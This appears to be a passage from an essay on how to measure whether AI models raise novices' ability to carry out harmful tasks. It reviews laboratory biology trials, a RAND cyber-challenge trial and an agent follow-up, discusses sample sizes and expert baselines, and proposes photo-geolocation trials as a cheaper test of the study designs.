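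Measuring steps also takes fewer people than measuring whole attacks. A trial needs about 370 people per group to detect the increase from 3.1% to 7.8% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. If everyone attempts all five steps, and a person's results on different steps correlate at 0.1, about 110 per group are enough to detect the ten-point gain per step. This works only if people who fail a step can still attempt the next one, so researchers have to give them a working starting point. In geolocation, for example, they could tell everyone the correct city before asking for the street.

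### Better steps without better results

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no uplift for the whole chain but some signs of it in the individual steps. Over eight weeks, 76 novices had only the internet, and 77 had the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work out how to do five tasks without scientific instruction, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

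The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together imitate making a virus. The rates for the separate tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
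| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Five people without AI and four people with it completed the core tasks. The difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. This result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). The forecast completion rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

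The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the four before it, so an early lead tends to persist. Using a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

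The results for individual steps differed from the result for the whole chain partly because different people succeeded at different tasks. Participants could try to produce the virus only after growing cells, so anyone who succeeded with both the virus and the DNA had completed the core tasks. Without AI, nine people produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. With AI, 14 produced the virus, 12 assembled the DNA, and four did both. If two more people in the AI group had done both, that group would have been ahead. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

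AI helped least with the task of assembling DNA. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last, which required two completely correct products. Participants with AI requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that incorrect advice was frequent and conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This matters for predicting the effect of future models, because bad advice becomes less of a problem as models improve, whereas a lack of hands-on skill might not.

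An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States suggests how a single step can account for nearly all of the difference between groups. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On their first attempt, one of the five people without AI succeeded, compared with three of the five with it. Four people without AI and all five with it completed the first day's work. One of those four and three of those five then completed the second day's work. Everyone who reached the third day finished.

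With so few people, a lead at least this large for the AI group would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are even harder to interpret. By then, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five without AI had too, but it describes only one success after the first, for a total of two. Experts had also helped participants who were stuck, so the second attempts didn't measure what people could do without expert help.

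The pilot is more useful for its advice on choosing a substitute task. The researchers recommend a task that is safe, representative of a realistic threat, divided into separate segments, and objectively scored. It should also be "resolving", meaning that few or no people in the control group can complete it. This leaves room for AI to help, but such a task can easily be too hard for both groups, as the larger trial's core tasks nearly were. A pilot should therefore check that at least some people can do the task, even if they are all experts.

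The Los Alamos researchers go further and argue that uplift studies should concentrate on detailed observation instead of hypothesis tests, because people and circumstances vary too much. That is sensible for a study of ten people. They noticed, for example, that an earlier version of the chatbot kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a success rate would not have revealed. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how large the uplift could be, and observation alone can't put an upper limit on it.

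### Novices with chatbots, and agents without novices

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial in cyber security, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people in different skill tiers attempted three chains of challenges, half of them with AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

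On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the uplift estimates for complete chains were not statistically significant. These results do not establish that novices gain more than technical people. If the results varied as much as in the running example, researchers would need about 310 people in each of the four cells to detect a 13-point difference in uplift, and this trial had fewer than 160 people altogether.

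Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Similarly, participants with AI in the laboratory trial were more likely to start each task. Onboarding does little to help people complete a chain with an almost impossible later step, but it could greatly increase the number of people who try.

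Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times faster. Neither figure was statistically significant, and both exclude everyone who failed. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the results apply to models with working safeguards.

The results were out of date before RAND published them in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which an AI model writes and runs commands by itself. Using models available in April, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

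This result measures raw capability rather than uplift, because no novices took part. But the gap between the two nearly disappears when a person can hand the whole task to an agent. Almost nobody completed the harder chains without AI, so the uplift for a novice who can install the program might be close to 100 points. Researchers should therefore run the newest agents on their tasks shortly before publishing a human trial, and again whenever someone wants to rely on the result. They also need to reset the target computers after each run, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another had left behind.

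Complete success on practice systems doesn't show that a novice could break into a well-run company, because the practice computers had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. Defenders can also use AI. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders. Such tests are more expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, so there is no fixed right answer, as there is when locating a photograph.

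### What to borrow from geolocation

None of these three trials measured experts without AI on the same tasks as the novices. The laboratory trials recruited only novices, and RAND studied people below expert level. Without an expert baseline, the low success rates are hard to interpret. If experienced biologists could complete the core tasks 90% of the time, the novices' 6.6% would show how much skill the work needs. If the biologists managed only 20% in the same eight weeks, the schedule or the equipment would be a large part of the problem. The lowered target for virus production reflected what the researchers' own staff could achieve, but this isn't a baseline for the whole chain.

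Measuring experts is easier when they can work at a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, has a baseline from biologists with a PhD or similar industry experience. The researchers checked the biologists' CVs, gave them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each completed task. To detect cheating, the researchers took screenshots and compared the answers with those of AI models. A geolocation team could similarly compare participants' pins with chatbots' wrong answers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses PhD holders as a baseline for written questions, on which they scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. It grades cyber tasks by the experience they require, from less than one year to more than ten.

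An expert baseline in the laboratory would cost more but would probably still be affordable. Thirty experts working all 156 hours of the laboratory trial would cost about $187,000 at $40 an hour, the least that the *ABC-Bench* biologists would have earned. The trial itself cost $1.9 million, according to one of its researchers, Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. He also expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, because success at novel research is difficult to define. An expert baseline on this trial's established tasks would avoid that problem.

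The middle grade, people with some training, may matter even more in biology than in geolocation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. The RAND results weakly suggest the opposite for cyber attacks. A trial with three grades could test this directly in either field.

In cyber security, the control group's ordinary tools should include attack programs that other people wrote, which unskilled hackers have long used. In biology, they include videos and published methods, which helped more than half of the laboratory trial's control group learn to grow cells.

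A control group is just as necessary when the finding is alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. This comparison shows uplift, and it fits with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found for novices on computer-based biology tasks. The article also quotes a finding that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". That is worrying, but it is evidence of uplift only if similar novices without AI usually fail.

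These studies can also set a tolerable limit on uplift in advance, but showing that uplift is below it is much harder. Under the five-point limit from the geolocation example, the laboratory trial's result would be unclear because its interval extends to 6.9 points. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of five points. It needs about 9,700 per group to rule out one point, and even one point might be far too much for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

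Testing a single essential step in an attack chain partly avoids this problem. If 300 people with AI attempt the step and none succeeds, we can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. The success rate for the whole chain, and therefore the uplift, must then also be below 1%. This takes far fewer people than comparing complete attacks. However, it works only if the substitute step is no harder than the real one, attackers cannot bypass that step, and attackers are no more capable than the participants. A new model could also make the result obsolete within months, as happened with the cyber challenges.

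### Does a photograph say anything about weapons?

A critic could object that geolocation is too easy a test for us to learn anything about weapons from it. It has few steps, takes an evening and needs no laboratory. A stalker can work alone, whereas someone making a weapon may need a team, money, secrecy and months of practice. Even the eight-week laboratory trial was very different from making a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and kept the tasks separate for safety. They scored the tasks as a chain, although participants never used the product of one task in the next.

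How much a model helps people find homes from photographs is no evidence of how much it helps them make weapons. But a geolocation trial can test the study design. It can show whether researchers are able to keep chatbots away from a control group, whether larger prizes change the measured uplift, whether two groups of experts produce the same baseline, and how well a model's score when working alone predicts what novices achieve with it. If the prediction is poor for photographs, where researchers can check every answer, they should be slow to trust it in biology, where they can't.

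Geolocation trials are also quick enough to repeat. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and Righetti proposes running large biology trials about twice a year, with cheaper tests for the models released in between. A team could practise on photographs with each new model and correct its own mistakes before spending $1.9 million on a biology trial.

Some problems, such as people dropping out or slowly learning to use a model well, do not appear in one evening. Researchers could imitate a few of them with a longer task built from investigators' ordinary work. Participants might locate a photograph, work out when it was taken, find a second picture of the same event, and write up the proof for an editor. Every stage would be lawful and easy to score. Half the participants could carry their own mistakes from one stage to the next, while the other half received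 the correct answer after each stage. Comparing the groups would show how well results for separate steps predict success on a whole chain, which the laboratory trial was too small to settle.
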